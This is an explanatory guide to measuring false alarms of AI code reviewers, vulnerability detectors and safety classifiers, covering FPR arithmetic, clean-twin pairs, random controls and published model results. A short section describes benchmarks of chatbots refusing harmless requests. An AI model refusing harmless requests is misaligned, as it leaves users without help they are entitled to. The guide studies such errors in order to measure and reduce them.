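# How to build test sets that measure the false alarms of AI reviewers and detectors

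## What a false-positive rate measures

An AI reviewer or detector examines an item and either flags it as defective or leaves it alone. The item can be a proposed change to a program, a function that may contain a security hole, a possibly dangerous request to a chatbot, or an essay that a language model may have written. Every such system makes two kinds of error, missing some defective items and flagging some clean ones.

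The second kind of error is a false alarm, or false positive. Someone has to take the time to investigate each one, and people who see enough of them stop investigating. According to *How Accurate Is AI Code Review?* (Shah, 2026), the makers of Coverity, a program that checks source code without running it, reported in 2010 that users ignore such a tool once its false-positive rate passes about 30%.

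To measure false alarms, an evaluator runs the system on a set of items known to be clean (the negative set) and counts the flags. Choosing those items is most of the difficulty, and the choice has a large effect on the result. The arithmetic comes first because several published guides get it wrong.

### The confusion table

Suppose the evaluator has a reference standard, a trustworthy procedure for deciding whether each item is defective or clean. Every item then falls into one of four cells.

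| | Item is defective | Item is clean |
|---|---|---|
| System flags it | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| System leaves it unflagged | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Four rates follow from the counts in these cells:

- False-positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN), the share of clean items that the system flags.
- Specificity = TN / (FP + TN), the share of clean items that it leaves unflagged. This equals 1 minus the FPR.
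- Recall, which medicine calls sensitivity, = TP / (TP + FN), the share of defective items that it flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that are defective.

The FPR and specificity use only the right-hand column of the table, and recall uses only the left. Precision uses the top row, which includes both columns, so it depends on how many defective and clean items the evaluator included in the test set.

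*An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) defines the FPR for code in the same way, as the number of secure samples the model misclassifies divided by the total number of secure samples. It also shows why accuracy, the share of all items classified correctly, is a poor substitute. If one function in 100 is vulnerable, a model that labels every function secure is 99% accurate. Its FPR and recall are both zero, so a low FPR means little unless the recall is reported too.

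### Prevalence and precision

Suppose a reviewer with a recall of 80% and an FPR of 5% checks 10,000 code changes, of which 1% are defective. It flags 80 of the 100 defective changes and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 clean ones.

| | Defective | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Unflagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is 80 / 575, or about 14%. Roughly six flags in seven are false, even though the system handles 95% of clean changes correctly. Clean changes outnumber defective ones 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging just 5% of them still produces many false alarms.

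In general, if *p* is the prevalence of defects (the share of items that are defective), *r* the recall and *f* the FPR, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Holding the reviewer fixed and changing only the prevalence gives the following, again for 10,000 changes.

| Prevalence | True alarms | False alarms | FPR | Precision | 1 minus precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 5% | 94% | 6% |
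| 10% | 800 | 450 | 5% | 64% | 36% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 5% | 14% | 86% |
| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | 5% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

*SAGA* (2026), a paper on a vulnerability detector for Python, gives a smaller example of how precision depends on the number of clean locations in the test set. A tool that flags 9 of 10 vulnerable locations and 2 of 10 clean ones has a precision of 82%. With 90 clean locations instead of 10, the same tool produces 18 false alarms and its precision drops to 33%, while its recall (90%) and specificity (80%) do not change.

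Defect rates vary a good deal in practice. Yim's *Predicting Likely-Vulnerable Code Changes* (2024) found that about 7.4% of the merged changes in one part of Android had introduced a vulnerability. At that rate, the reviewer in the example would have a precision of about 56%. But Yim chose a media component that was known for its many vulnerabilities and that engineers had tested unusually hard, so most projects probably have a lower rate.

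This is why precision on a constructed test set does not directly give a system's precision in use. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, make the same point about medical studies that recruit patients and healthy controls separately. The investigator sets the ratio of the two groups, so the data do not reflect the prevalence of the disease. A code benchmark that matches each defective function with one clean function has a prevalence of 50%, so its precision figures belong to the top row of the table above. *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026), a survey of vulnerability-detection research, found that papers still mostly report precision, recall and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), and warned that better scores may just reflect a favourable class ratio.

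### Why 1 minus precision is a different number

In the worked example, the FPR is 5% and 1 minus precision, also called the false discovery rate, is 86%. Both measure false alarms, which may be why people mix them up, but the FPR is the 495 false alarms divided by the 9,900 clean changes, while the false discovery rate is the same 495 divided by the 575 flags.

Guides to AI code review regularly use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of flags that are false. *What Level of False Positives Is Acceptable in AI Code Review*, a guide by Sood from the vendor CodeAnt AI, defines the rate this way, as 1 minus precision. Further down, it gives the formula as FP / (FP + TN) "or FP% of total flags", although the two have different denominators. It uses a third denominator, pull requests (changes submitted for review), when it estimates that a team with 50 pull requests a week and a 15% rate will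 see 7.5 false flags. Elsewhere it assumes five comments on each pull request, and 15% of those 250 comments would be 37.5.

Another vendor, Graphite, quotes an industry false-positive rate of 5–15% and explains it as 5 to 15 false alarms in every 100 flagged issues. The same mistake appears in a calculation by tianpan.co (2026), which multiplies a "10% FPR" by 30 comments per pull request and 50 pull requests a week to get 150 wasted readings. That calculation works only if 10% is the share of comments that are wrong.

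The usage is older than language models. According to Shah, Google's Tricorder programme disabled a code analyser when its "effective false positive rate" went above 10%, which Google judged from developers' clicks on "Not useful" and "Please fix". Developers were reacting only to warnings the analyser had raised, so clean code without a warning was never counted. The false discovery rate is still worth monitoring, because a developer deciding whether to open the next comment cares how often comments are wrong. But it is misleading to compare it with a true FPR or use it in a formula that requires one.

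If the reviewer in the example had a "false-positive rate" of 5% in Graphite's sense, its precision would be 95%. With 80 true alarms, it would raise about 4 false ones among the 9,900 clean changes, which is a real FPR of roughly 0.04%. A buyer who took the 5% to be the real FPR would expect 495 false alarms.

The two numbers are equal only when there are as many true positives as true negatives, or when there are no false alarms. A good system comes close to the first condition on a balanced test set, as the 50% row above shows (5% against 6%), so somebody who works only with balanced benchmarks may never notice the difference. The difference is clear on real changes. Yim tested a conventional machine-learning classifier on 7,453 normal changes and 585 that had introduced a vulnerability. The classifier flagged 62 of the normal changes and 352 of the vulnerable ones. Its FPR is 62 / 7,453,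 or 0.8%, while 1 minus precision is 62 / 414, or 15%.

Yim's own text puts the share of normal changes misclassified at 3.9%, which matches neither figure. It is calculated as 1 − 0.992 × 0.969, where the first factor is the specificity and the second is the share of unflagged changes that were normal. The product of those two has no standard meaning as an error rate. The same formula reproduces the 1.7% false-positive rate in the paper's abstract. That rate is for a later test in which the classifier passed 99.8% of normal changes, so the FPR was about 0.2%. Readers comparing systems do better to look for the four counts and calculate the rate from them.

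Some vendors define the false-positive rate (FPR) correctly. DeepSource's *What is False Positive Rate?* gives the correct formula and an example of 1,000 code patterns, of which 100 are vulnerable, and a scanner that flags 120, 80 of them correctly. From these numbers, the FPR is 40 / 900, about 4%, while the false discovery rate is 40 / 120, about 33%. Future AGI's *AI Code Review Tools* points out the confusion between the two rates. It also argues that nobody can compute a true FPR for a pull-request reviewer, because the true negatives are all the lines on which the tool correctly posted no comment.

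That objection applies when the test scores findings, meaning individual problems reported within a change. It doesn't apply when the system gives a verdict on the whole change, because anyone can count clean changes. Future AGI recommends running tools on a control group of clean pull requests. Every flag on such a group is false, so the false discovery rate is 100% for any tool that flags anything. The share of clean pull requests that a tool flags is an FPR, and it varies from tool to tool.

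### What an FPR belongs to

A false-positive rate (FPR) depends on the system, its configuration, and the negative set. It is not a fixed property of a tool, although people speak of "the FPR of this tool" as though it were.

Many detectors give each item a score and flag it when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more defects but raises more false alarms, and a detector that flags everything has a recall and an FPR of 100%. *When Labels Are Scarce* therefore asks authors to state the operating point, including how they chose the threshold. Pavlou and colleagues want the threshold fixed before the test, because an investigator who picks the best cutoff after seeing the results will overstate the detector's accuracy.

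A language model's prompt can act as its threshold. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models to judge whether code met a written requirement. The code came from collections of short programming exercises, with one correct and one buggy solution per exercise. (Jin and Chen treat correct code as the positive class, so their false-negative rate is the FPR as defined here.) With a prompt that asked only for a yes or no, GPT-4o rejected 43 of the correct solutions in the HumanEval collection (26.2%) and accepted 4 buggy ones. With a fuller prompt that also asked for an explanation and a repair whenever the answer was no, it rejected 120 of the same correct solutions (73.2%) and accepted no buggy ones.

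Gemini 2.0 Flash's result changed much less between the same two prompts, from 25.6% to 34.1%, so the effect of a prompt depends on the model. Newer models have replaced both of these, and the percentages may not apply to them.

Changing the clean items can matter as much. In the same study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet with the yes-or-no prompt rejected 26.2% of the correct solutions in HumanEval and 58.5% of those in MBPP, another collection of short Python exercises, so the model has no single FPR.

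*SAGA* compared its detector with existing scanners on 108 vulnerabilities, using the code before and after each fix. Bandit, a widely used security scanner for Python, had a specificity between 10% and 18%, depending on how strictly the scoring matched locations, which is an FPR above 80%. The scoring counted only locations that a tool had flagged or that the evaluators had tied to the vulnerability. It left out the many other lines on which Bandit raised no alarm, so the FPR is not the share of all lines that Bandit flags. In medicine, the choice of test cases more often makes specificity look too high. Pavlou and colleagues describe studies whose controls are the "healthiest of the healthy", which makes specificity look better than it would be among the patients a clinic sees.

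A usable statement of a false-positive rate has to name the model, the prompt, and the set of correct items the model was tested on. For example, GPT-4o, given the yes-or-no prompt, rejects 26% of the correct solutions in HumanEval. If the statement leaves out which correct solutions were used, readers can't check the number or compare it with others.

### Two kinds of clean item

Choosing a negative set often means choosing between two designs, which three short C functions can illustrate. In this example, all three belong to the same project, and `name` is a fixed-size character array inside `struct user`.

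```c
/* A: defective */
int set_name(struct user *u, const char *src, size_t len)
{
    memcpy(u->name, src, len);
    u->name[len] = '\0';
    return 0;
}

/* B: the same function with the check added */
int set_name(struct user *u, const char *src, size_t len)
{
    if (len >= sizeof(u->name))
        return -1;
    memcpy(u->name, src, len);
    u->name[len] = '\0';
    return 0;
}

/* C: an unrelated function */
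size_t count_active(const struct user *users, size_t n)
{
    size_t total = 0;
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        if (users[i].active)
            total++;
    return total;
}
```

Function A copies `len` characters into `name` without checking that they fit. If a caller passes too large a value, the copy overwrites adjacent memory, which is a classic security hole. Function B rejects such a value before copying. Function C counts the active users and does no copying.

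B is a near-identical clean distractor, meaning a clean item that differs from a defective one only in lacking the defect. It tests whether the detector can distinguish the defective code from nearly identical code in which an added check removes the defect. C is a random control, provided that the evaluator drew it at random from a stated pool, here the project's functions. Together with many others drawn the same way, it tests how often the detector raises a false alarm on the project's ordinary clean code.

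A crude detector that flags every function containing a call to `memcpy` would correctly flag A and wrongly flag B (the pair outcome is "both flagged"). On a negative set made up of functions like B, its FPR would be 100%. If 3% of the project's clean functions call `memcpy`, its FPR on a large random sample of those clean functions would be about 3%. Both measurements are accurate, but an evaluator who wants one figure for the whole project must weight the two kinds of item by how often each occurs there, rather than simply average the two rates.

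## Near-identical clean distractors

Most near-identical clean distractors for code come from real fixes. A project's version history keeps the code from before and after each change, so a published security fix often supplies one defective item and one clean item that differ by a few lines. When the history has no suitable case, evaluators write both versions by hand. Safety researchers also write pairs of prompts by hand.

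### From a fixing commit to a pair

A commit is one recorded change to a project's code. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, give a detailed procedure for turning commits into pairs. They used it to build PrimeVul, a set of C and C++ functions that several later paired tests reuse. The steps are these:

1. Collect commits that fix a known vulnerability. PrimeVul merges four earlier collections and leaves out a fifth, Devign, because many of its commits had nothing to do with security.
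2. Extract every function that the commit changed, once as it stood before the commit and once as it stood after.
3. Drop the commits that mix the fix with other work. Programmers often tidy or rename neighbouring code in the same commit, and older collections labelled every function touched as vulnerable. PrimeVul keeps a function only if it is the sole function that the commit changed, or if the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database points to it by name (or names its file, and the commit changed nothing else there).
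4. Remove duplicates. Ding and colleagues strip out spaces, tabs and line breaks, compute a hash (a short fingerprint) of what is left, and keep one function per hash. If the versions before and after the commit have the same hash, only the formatting changed, and they discard both.
5. Match each vulnerable function with its fixed version and keep the pairs that share at least 80% of their text.
6. Split the data by date, with the oldest commits for training and the newest for testing, and never divide one commit between the two.

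The third step matters most for the quality of the labels. Ding and colleagues cite counts in which only 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, one of the source collections, were actually vulnerable. They checked 50 functions labelled under each of their own two rules and found that 86% and 92% of the labels were correct. A separate problem is that the fixed function, the "clean" half of a pair, may contain another defect that nobody has reported.

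The fourth step is easy to get slightly wrong. DiverseVul, another of the sources, had already removed duplicates by hash, but without stripping the formatting first, and 3.3% of its vulnerable test functions still had a copy in the training data. BigVul contained identical functions with contradictory labels, because the version of a function after one commit was also the version before another.

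The rule about splits also applies to models that nobody trains on the data. Evaluators often put a few solved examples in the prompt, and *From Lab to Reality* (2025) excludes a whole pair from the test if either of its functions serves as an example. Information can also leak between twins in less obvious ways. The detector Phoenix reportedly judges 64.4% of PrimeVul's test pairs correctly, far more than its competitors. But *SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) points out that Phoenix first writes a specification of correct behaviour from both functions of the test pair and the message of the fixing commit. The pipeline has therefore already processed the answer before it judges either function.

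PrimeVul contains 5,480 pairs. Ding and colleagues count 564 in the test split, while later papers use 435, so percentages from different papers may be based on slightly different sets.

These twins can be very similar. Pinzger and colleagues marked the statements that an attacker could exploit, such as an unchecked `memcpy`, in the vulnerable functions from 200 of the test pairs. In 113 of the 200 functions (56%), the fix left all of those statements unchanged. Often it only inserted an earlier check, as in function B.

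Sometimes the check is in another function, so nobody can tell from the function alone whether it is safe. In *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories*, Yildiz, Teo and colleagues address this by supplying the whole project with each function. Their benchmark, JitVul, contains 1,758 commits in 879 pairs, one pair for each vulnerability taken from PrimeVul. For the fixed function, they supply the project as it stood after the fixing commit. For the vulnerable one, they trace the history back to the commit that gave the function its vulnerable form. This is an approximation, because a change elsewhere may have created the danger.

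### Hand-written pairs

Juliet is a test suite that the US National Security Agency's Center for Assured Software wrote for static-analysis tools, which check code without running it. The suite has tens of thousands of small test cases, each built around one type of flaw. A test case has a "bad" function that contains the flaw and one or more "good" functions that do much the same job safely. Some good functions keep the risky operation and feed it harmless data, while others keep the harmful data and add a check.

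The Center scores tools on these cases with a discrimination rate. A tool earns a discrimination when it reports the flaw in the bad function and doesn't report it in any of the good ones. The rate is the number of discriminations divided by the number of flaws, and it can never be higher than recall. The crude detector from the earlier example, which flags every call to `memcpy`, could have 100% recall on a set of `memcpy` flaws and a discrimination rate of zero.

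Hand-written pairs have reliable labels, because the author put the flaw there deliberately. They can also cover types of flaw for which few public fixes exist. But they are tidier than real code, and Ding and colleagues consider synthetic sets such as Juliet a poor match for vulnerabilities in real projects. Juliet's function names and comments also reveal which version is flawed, so an evaluator has to remove these clues before showing the code to a language model.

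One safe program in the OWASP Benchmark, a set of web-security exercises, would be unsafe if a single number were changed. The short Java program puts three values into a list: the word "safe", some text from the user, and the word "moresafe". It deletes the first value, reads the item at position 1 and inserts that item into a database query. Counting starts at 0, so position 1 now holds "moresafe" and the user's text never reaches the query. If the program read position 0 instead, an attacker could take over the query.

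In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tried the safe version on more than 25 models. Many, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1, reported a vulnerability, while some small open models followed the list correctly. Fort first ran the test in May 2025 and notes that later Claude models pass it. The exercise is old and well known, so it has probably been in many models' training data.

### Contrast prompts for safety classifiers

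A safety classifier decides whether a request to a chatbot is harmful, and it raises a false alarm when it blocks a harmless one. When the chatbot makes this decision itself, a false alarm is an unnecessary refusal. The same design works for both. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. In a typical safe prompt, the user asks how to kill a Python process, which means to stop a running program. Changing only "a Python process" to "a person" would make the request dangerous.

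The unsafe prompts measure recall, which exposes a model that simply answers everything.

Later sets are much larger because language models write most of the prompts. OR-Bench has a model generate harmful requests and rewrite them into harmless ones that still sound harmful, and FalseReject (2025) adds thousands of similar prompts. Most prompts in these sets are safe and have no unsafe counterpart, so the sets give an FPR on difficult clean items but not joint results on pairs. Their labels are also less certain than those of a code fix, since people can disagree about whether a borderline request is harmless.

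### The four pair outcomes

A detector examines the two members of a pair separately, with no indication that they are paired. Ding and colleagues sort the results into four outcomes. The correct one is flagging only the defective member, and the other three are flagging both, flagging neither, and flagging only the clean one.

Suppose a detector examines 100 pairs with the following results.

| | Clean twin flagged | Clean twin unflagged | Total |
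|---|---|---|---|
| Defective item flagged | 35 | 30 | 65 |
| Defective item unflagged | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The detector flags 65 of the 100 defective functions, for a recall of 65%, and 45 of the 100 clean twins, for an FPR of 45%. The difference of 20 percentage points is the defect's effect on the detector's answers, because the two sets of functions are otherwise nearly the same. If the defect had no effect, the detector would flag about as many of one set as of the other.

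The 35 pairs in which it flagged both functions cancel out in the subtraction, leaving 30 correct pairs minus 10 reversed ones, which is again 20. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) call this difference the net score in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*. Medicine has long used the same quantity, recall plus specificity minus 1, under the name Youden's index.

The share of correct pairs, here 30%, is the more popular score and the more misleading one, because guessing raises it. Consider a detector that ignores its input and flags each function with probability *p*. Cichoń and Dmitruk use this as their baseline, and its outcomes are

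- both flagged: *p*²
- neither flagged: (1 − *p*)²
- only the defective one flagged: *p*(1 − *p*)
- only the clean one flagged: *p*(1 − *p*).

A reviewer that flags each item at random with probability *p* = 0.5 gets 25% of the pairs right and reverses another 25%, so its net score is zero. The net score is also zero for every other value of *p*.

Recall and FPR don't determine the share of correct pairs either. A detector with the same 65% recall and 45% FPR could get as few as 20 pairs right, if it flagged both functions in 45 pairs, neither in 35, and reversed none. It could also get 55 right, if it flagged both in 10 pairs and reversed 35. The net score is 20 in each case. All four counts are worth publishing because a user would want to know that the second detector gives inconsistent answers about nearly identical code, and because a significance test on paired results requires them.

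F1, the usual summary of precision and recall, is a worse measure on balanced pairs. A detector that flags everything has 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 67%. Cichoń and Dmitruk ran seven models on six sets of pairs and compared F1 with the pair outcomes across the 42 combinations. F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both functions. Its correlation with the share of pairs the model judged correctly was only 0.16, with a margin of error that included zero.

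The net score credits the detector for responding to anything the fix changed, even if that isn't the defect. In 87.5% of Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs, the fixed function is longer, because most fixes add code. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of language models to identify the vulnerable function in each pair. It chose correctly in 78% of pairs of nearly equal length, but in only about 55% of pairs whose fix had removed code. The classifier seems to have learned to recognize added checks, and a detector trained on such data could learn the same shortcut. An evaluator can test for this by separately scoring the pairs whose fix deletes or replaces code.

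### Paired results from 2023 to 2026

In December 2023, Ullah, Han and colleagues ran one of the first paired tests of general language models, described in *Can Large Language Models Identify And Reason About Security Vulnerabilities?* Their benchmark, now known as SecLLMHolmes, has 24 hand-written pairs covering eight types of flaw, and 15 pairs from real projects. For the real pairs, they chose vulnerabilities published in 2023 so that the models could not have seen them in training.

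One hand-written pair shows how accuracy can hide the pair outcomes. The flawed version writes past the end of a buffer. Ullah and colleagues asked five models the same plain question ten times, with randomness set to the minimum. Three models flagged both versions every time, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cleared both every time. All five were therefore right in exactly half their answers, though none distinguished the two programs. Google's codechat-bison, one of the three that flagged both, cleared both when a different prompt assigned it the role of a security expert.

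GPT-4 did much better across all the hand-written programs, with 43 of 48 correct under its best prompts. On the real pairs, every model made mistakes, and the models often reported fixed code as still vulnerable.

PrimeVul produced similar results on a larger scale. The table below shows its outcomes and some from Cichoń and Dmitruk, who tested newer models on 1,000 pairs from several sources. The last three columns are sums and differences of the outcomes. All figures are percentages except those in the last column, which are percentage points.

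| Test and model | Both flagged | Only defective | Neither | Only clean | Recall | FPR | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues: StarCoder2, trained on PrimeVul | 8.2 | 2.3 | 88.3 | 1.2 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 1.1 |
| Ding and colleagues: GPT-4, two examples in the prompt | 71.6 | 5.1 | 21.5 | 1.8 | 76.8 | 73.4 | 3.4 |
| Ding and colleagues: GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 54.3 | 12.9 | 24.5 | 8.3 | 67.2 | 62.6 | 4.6 |
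| Cichoń and Dmitruk: Qwen3-8B | 44.3 | 20.7 | 23.7 | 11.2 | 65.0 | 55.5 | 9.5 |
| Cichoń and Dmitruk: GPT-5.2 | 81.9 | 11.1 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 93.0 | 83.8 | 9.2 |
| Cichoń and Dmitruk: Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.3 | 17.7 | 27.1 | 1.9 | 71.0 | 55.2 | 15.8 |
| Cichoń and Dmitruk: Grok 4.3 | 53.0 | 25.4 | 17.9 | 3.7 | 78.4 | 56.7 | 21.7 |

StarCoder2 has a much lower FPR than GPT-4 (9.4% versus 73.4%) because it hardly flags anything, and its recall is just as low. Neither model could really tell the two samples in a pair apart. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's share of correct pairs from 5.1% to 12.9%, but reversed pairs increased almost as much, so the net score improved only a little.

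GPT-4 did slightly better than chance, though not by enough to be useful. Ding and colleagues describe it as no better than random guessing because their random guesser got 22.7% of the pairs right, but the guesser also reversed 24.7% of them, for a net score of about −2.

The share of correct pairs can be misleading for small models too. Qwen3-8B gets more pairs right than Opus 4.8 (20.7% against 17.7%) but has a lower net score because it reverses six times as many pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested 61 open models on the same pairs, bringing the total to 68. For 37 of them, they could not distinguish the net score from zero. Of the 68 models, 64 gave both functions in a pair the same answer more often than they would if the answers were independent, so most of what drives a verdict must be in the text the two functions share.

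On JitVul, Yildiz and colleagues compared GPT-4o given only the function with GPT-4o as an agent that could look up other functions in the project before answering. Given only the function and a basic prompt, GPT-4o had an F1 of 66.0%, almost exactly what a detector would get by flagging everything, and got 1.0% of the pairs right. The agent had a lower F1, 57.8%, but got 17.6% of the pairs right. Choosing between them by F1 would therefore favour the setup that almost never recognises a fix.

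Yildiz and colleagues also read the models' explanations. After a fix, the models tended to find fault with the newly added check and speculate about ways around it.

The newest results come from Pinzger and colleagues, whose system, SBVUL, also uses agents with access to the project. One agent looks for exploitable statements, and a second tries to confirm or rule out each one. The system flags a function if the second agent confirms any of them. With Claude Opus 5.5, it got 42.0% of 200 PrimeVul pairs right. The best earlier approach reported 33.8%, but on all 435 pairs, so the comparison is not exact. Across the four models and various settings tested, SBVUL flagged between 23% and 61% of the fixed functions.

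At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 5.5 flagged 94% of the vulnerable functions and 54% of the fixed ones, a net score of 40 points. That is well above every score in the table, but the model is newer, it could read the rest of the project, and the pairs are different, so we can't tell which of these raised the score. The FPR is almost the same as Opus 4.8's 55%, so nearly all of the gain is in recall.

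*TREAT* (2025), a framework for testing code models, reports that GPT-4.1 labels 90.8% of pairs correctly, which doesn't fit with the other published figures. A model that gets 90.8% of pairs right must get at least 90.8% of the individual functions right, yet the best accuracy on single functions in the same framework is 69.5%. Showing the models both functions of a pair at once might explain the gap, because picking the worse of two functions is much easier than judging one alone. Otherwise, the figure needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

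### The FreeBSD function

A dispute in April 2026 shows what a test without clean twins can miss. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected partners. Its best-known find was a 17-year-old security hole in the FreeBSD operating system that let an attacker take complete control of a machine over the network.

The vulnerable code has the same form as function A. The function `svc_rpc_gss_validate` copies login data from a network packet into a 128-byte buffer. Other fields already occupy part of the buffer, leaving fewer than 100 bytes free, but the packet can supply up to 400. The function did not check the length before copying.

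Fort founded AISLE, which sells a system for finding vulnerabilities. He copied the function from FreeBSD, added some context about where its data came from, and gave it to eight small or cheap models. All eight found the bug, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters. Fort concluded that detecting this bug no longer required a restricted frontier model.

A reader, Chase Brower, then gave one of those models, GPT-OSS-20b, the patched version of the function. It still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a fair test, and on 9 April he added results from three runs of each of six models on both versions. The models found the bug in all 18 runs on the unpatched function. Their results on the patched function differed as follows.

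| Model | Runs that still reported a vulnerability |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 |
| All six | 12 of 18 |

Recall was 100% and the FPR was 67%. These totals exclude a seventh model, Gemma 4, which completed only some of the runs. The most common argument for the false alarms was that the length could be negative and so pass the new check. FreeBSD stores the length as an unsigned number, so it can't be negative. Even if it were signed, C would convert a negative length to a huge positive number for the comparison, and the check would reject it.

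GPT-OSS-20b found the vulnerability in every run on the vulnerable function, but it gave the same answer after the vulnerability was fixed, so its correct answers are weak evidence that it understood the code. The first round of results could not have revealed this problem. GPT-OSS-120b was right about both versions every time, so the original claim still holds for that model.

These results support only limited conclusions, because all 36 runs concern one function and three runs of the same model are not three independent tests. The prompt asked the models to assess the code for vulnerabilities, and Fort acknowledges that this probably nudged them towards finding some. A more neutral prompt might have lowered both false alarms and recall.

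AISLE also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Fort had argued from the start that the system built around a model matters more than the model itself. He reads the false alarms as further support because such a system can filter them out. That may be true, but he did not test a filter in this experiment.

### Where pairs fall short

Pairs exist only where somebody has found and fixed a defect, so unnoticed vulnerabilities are missing. Vulnerabilities that programmers fixed by deleting the function are missing too, because no clean version is left. PrimeVul's filtering rules also favour small fixes confined to one function, which are the easiest to label and may not be typical. A few busy projects can also dominate. Pinzger and colleagues could retrieve the code for 414 PrimeVul test pairs. TensorFlow, the Linux kernel and the text editor Vim supplied 43% of these, so the team capped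 each project at ten pairs in its own sample.

Public pairs may also be in the training data of the models under test. PrimeVul, the source of both JitVul and Pinzger and colleagues' 200 pairs, has been public since 2024. Cichoń and Dmitruk could not rule out contamination for any of the public sets that they dated to before the models' release. A model that has memorised a fix could recognise the corrected version without analysing it, which would make the FPR too low. Using vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training ended, as Ullah and colleagues did, avoids the problem only until newer models are trained on them.

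The greatest risk is assuming that the FPR on clean twins will hold in daily work. About 3% of the functions in PrimeVul's full, unpaired test set are vulnerable. At that prevalence, Opus 5.5's 94% recall and 54% FPR would give a precision of about 5%, or about 19 false alarms for every true one. This estimate is right only if the system flags ordinary clean functions as often as recently repaired ones. Like the crude `memcpy` detector, it may well flag ordinary functions far less often, and only a test on such functions can measure the rate.

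## Random controls

An evaluator can estimate how often a detector flags ordinary clean functions by running it on a random sample of them and counting the flags. "Random" describes only how the evaluator picks items from a pool, so a sample of last month's pull requests and a sample of encyclopaedia articles can both be random. A description of the test therefore has to state where the items in the pool came from, what period they cover, and what the evaluator left out.

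### Four common pools

Live traffic is the closest pool because it is the target population. The evaluator takes consecutive inputs over a stated period, or a random sample of them, and keeps the untidy ones, such as half-finished changes and machine-generated files. The clean items then have the same mix of projects, lengths, topics and styles as in daily work, so the FPR estimates the false alarm rate that users will experience. The estimate may not hold for later use, because next year's inputs may differ from this year's.

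The drawback is that nobody has labelled live inputs. When defects are rare enough, the evaluator can skip the labelling and count every flag as false. *Comparison of Static Application Security Testing Tools and Large Language Models* (2024) did this with whole repositories. On average only 0.008% to 0.18% of their functions were vulnerable, so the share of functions that a tool flagged was close to its FPR. With prevalence *p*, recall *r* and FPR *f*, the share flagged is

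*m* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*), and therefore *m* − *f* = *p*(*r* − *f*).

The two rates can never differ by more than *p*, which here is at most 0.18 percentage points. That difference is negligible for a scanner that flags 10% of functions. But if a scanner flags only 0.2%, most of its flags could be correct, so the approximation is useless.

When live inputs are unavailable, the next best pool is clean items from the same repository and period as the defective ones. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (2024) built the Real-Vul data set this way from ten C and C++ projects. For each project, it took the functions in a copy of the repository dated just after the last security fix in a given part of the data, such as the training data. The last fix in the training data for FFmpeg, a video library, was on 30 May 2018, so the copy dates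 from 31 May. Real-Vul labels these functions "uncertain" rather than clean because nobody had inspected them individually.

The FPR on this pool estimates how often a detector raises false alarms on safe functions from one project at one time. The detector can't use project or date as a shortcut, because both are the same for the two classes, but it can still use length or topic if vulnerable functions tend to be longer or to do particular jobs, such as reading files. *Cyber-JEV* (2026), a paper on training language models to find vulnerabilities, found signs that an earlier detector favoured long functions. A simple check is to calculate the FPR separately for short, medium and long functions.

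A single repository can supply more than one pool of clean code. The Devign collection took its clean functions from security-related commits to FFmpeg and the emulator QEMU that did not fix a vulnerability. Four security researchers spent 600 hours sorting the commits, according to *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023). Because Devign's clean functions come from commits, they are all functions that somebody was about to edit. They are suitable for testing a tool that reviews security-related changes, but not one that scans every file, where programmers may not have touched most of the code for years.

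A third pool is clean code from other repositories. It helps estimate how a system behaves on unfamiliar projects, such as a new customer's code. It also allows the worst of the shortcuts, because a detector can learn to recognise the source of the code if most of the defective items come from one source and the clean ones from another.

*Cyber-JEV* measured how large this effect can be. It trained a model on a mixture of sources that included vulnerable functions from an outside source but not the clean functions that belong with them. A simple classifier could then use the model's internal activations to tell which source a function came from, with an AUROC of 0.869. (AUROC is the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing.) The model flagged 94.0% of 1,924 clean functions from the outside source. Adding the fixed versions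 of the vulnerable functions to the training data lowered this FPR only to 89.9%. Also adding unchanged functions from the same files lowered it to 41.5%.

A test that used only clean functions from the main source would have missed the problem. A model may also learn the opposite shortcut and pass everything from an outside source that supplies only clean functions, which would make its FPR on that source misleadingly low.

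Controls drawn from generic text or code are the easiest to collect and the least like what the tool will check in use. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the web pages that AI search engines cite, first tested two commercial detectors of AI-written text, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human-written texts. It drew them at random from RAID, a public benchmark that includes research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles. Neither detector flagged any of the texts.

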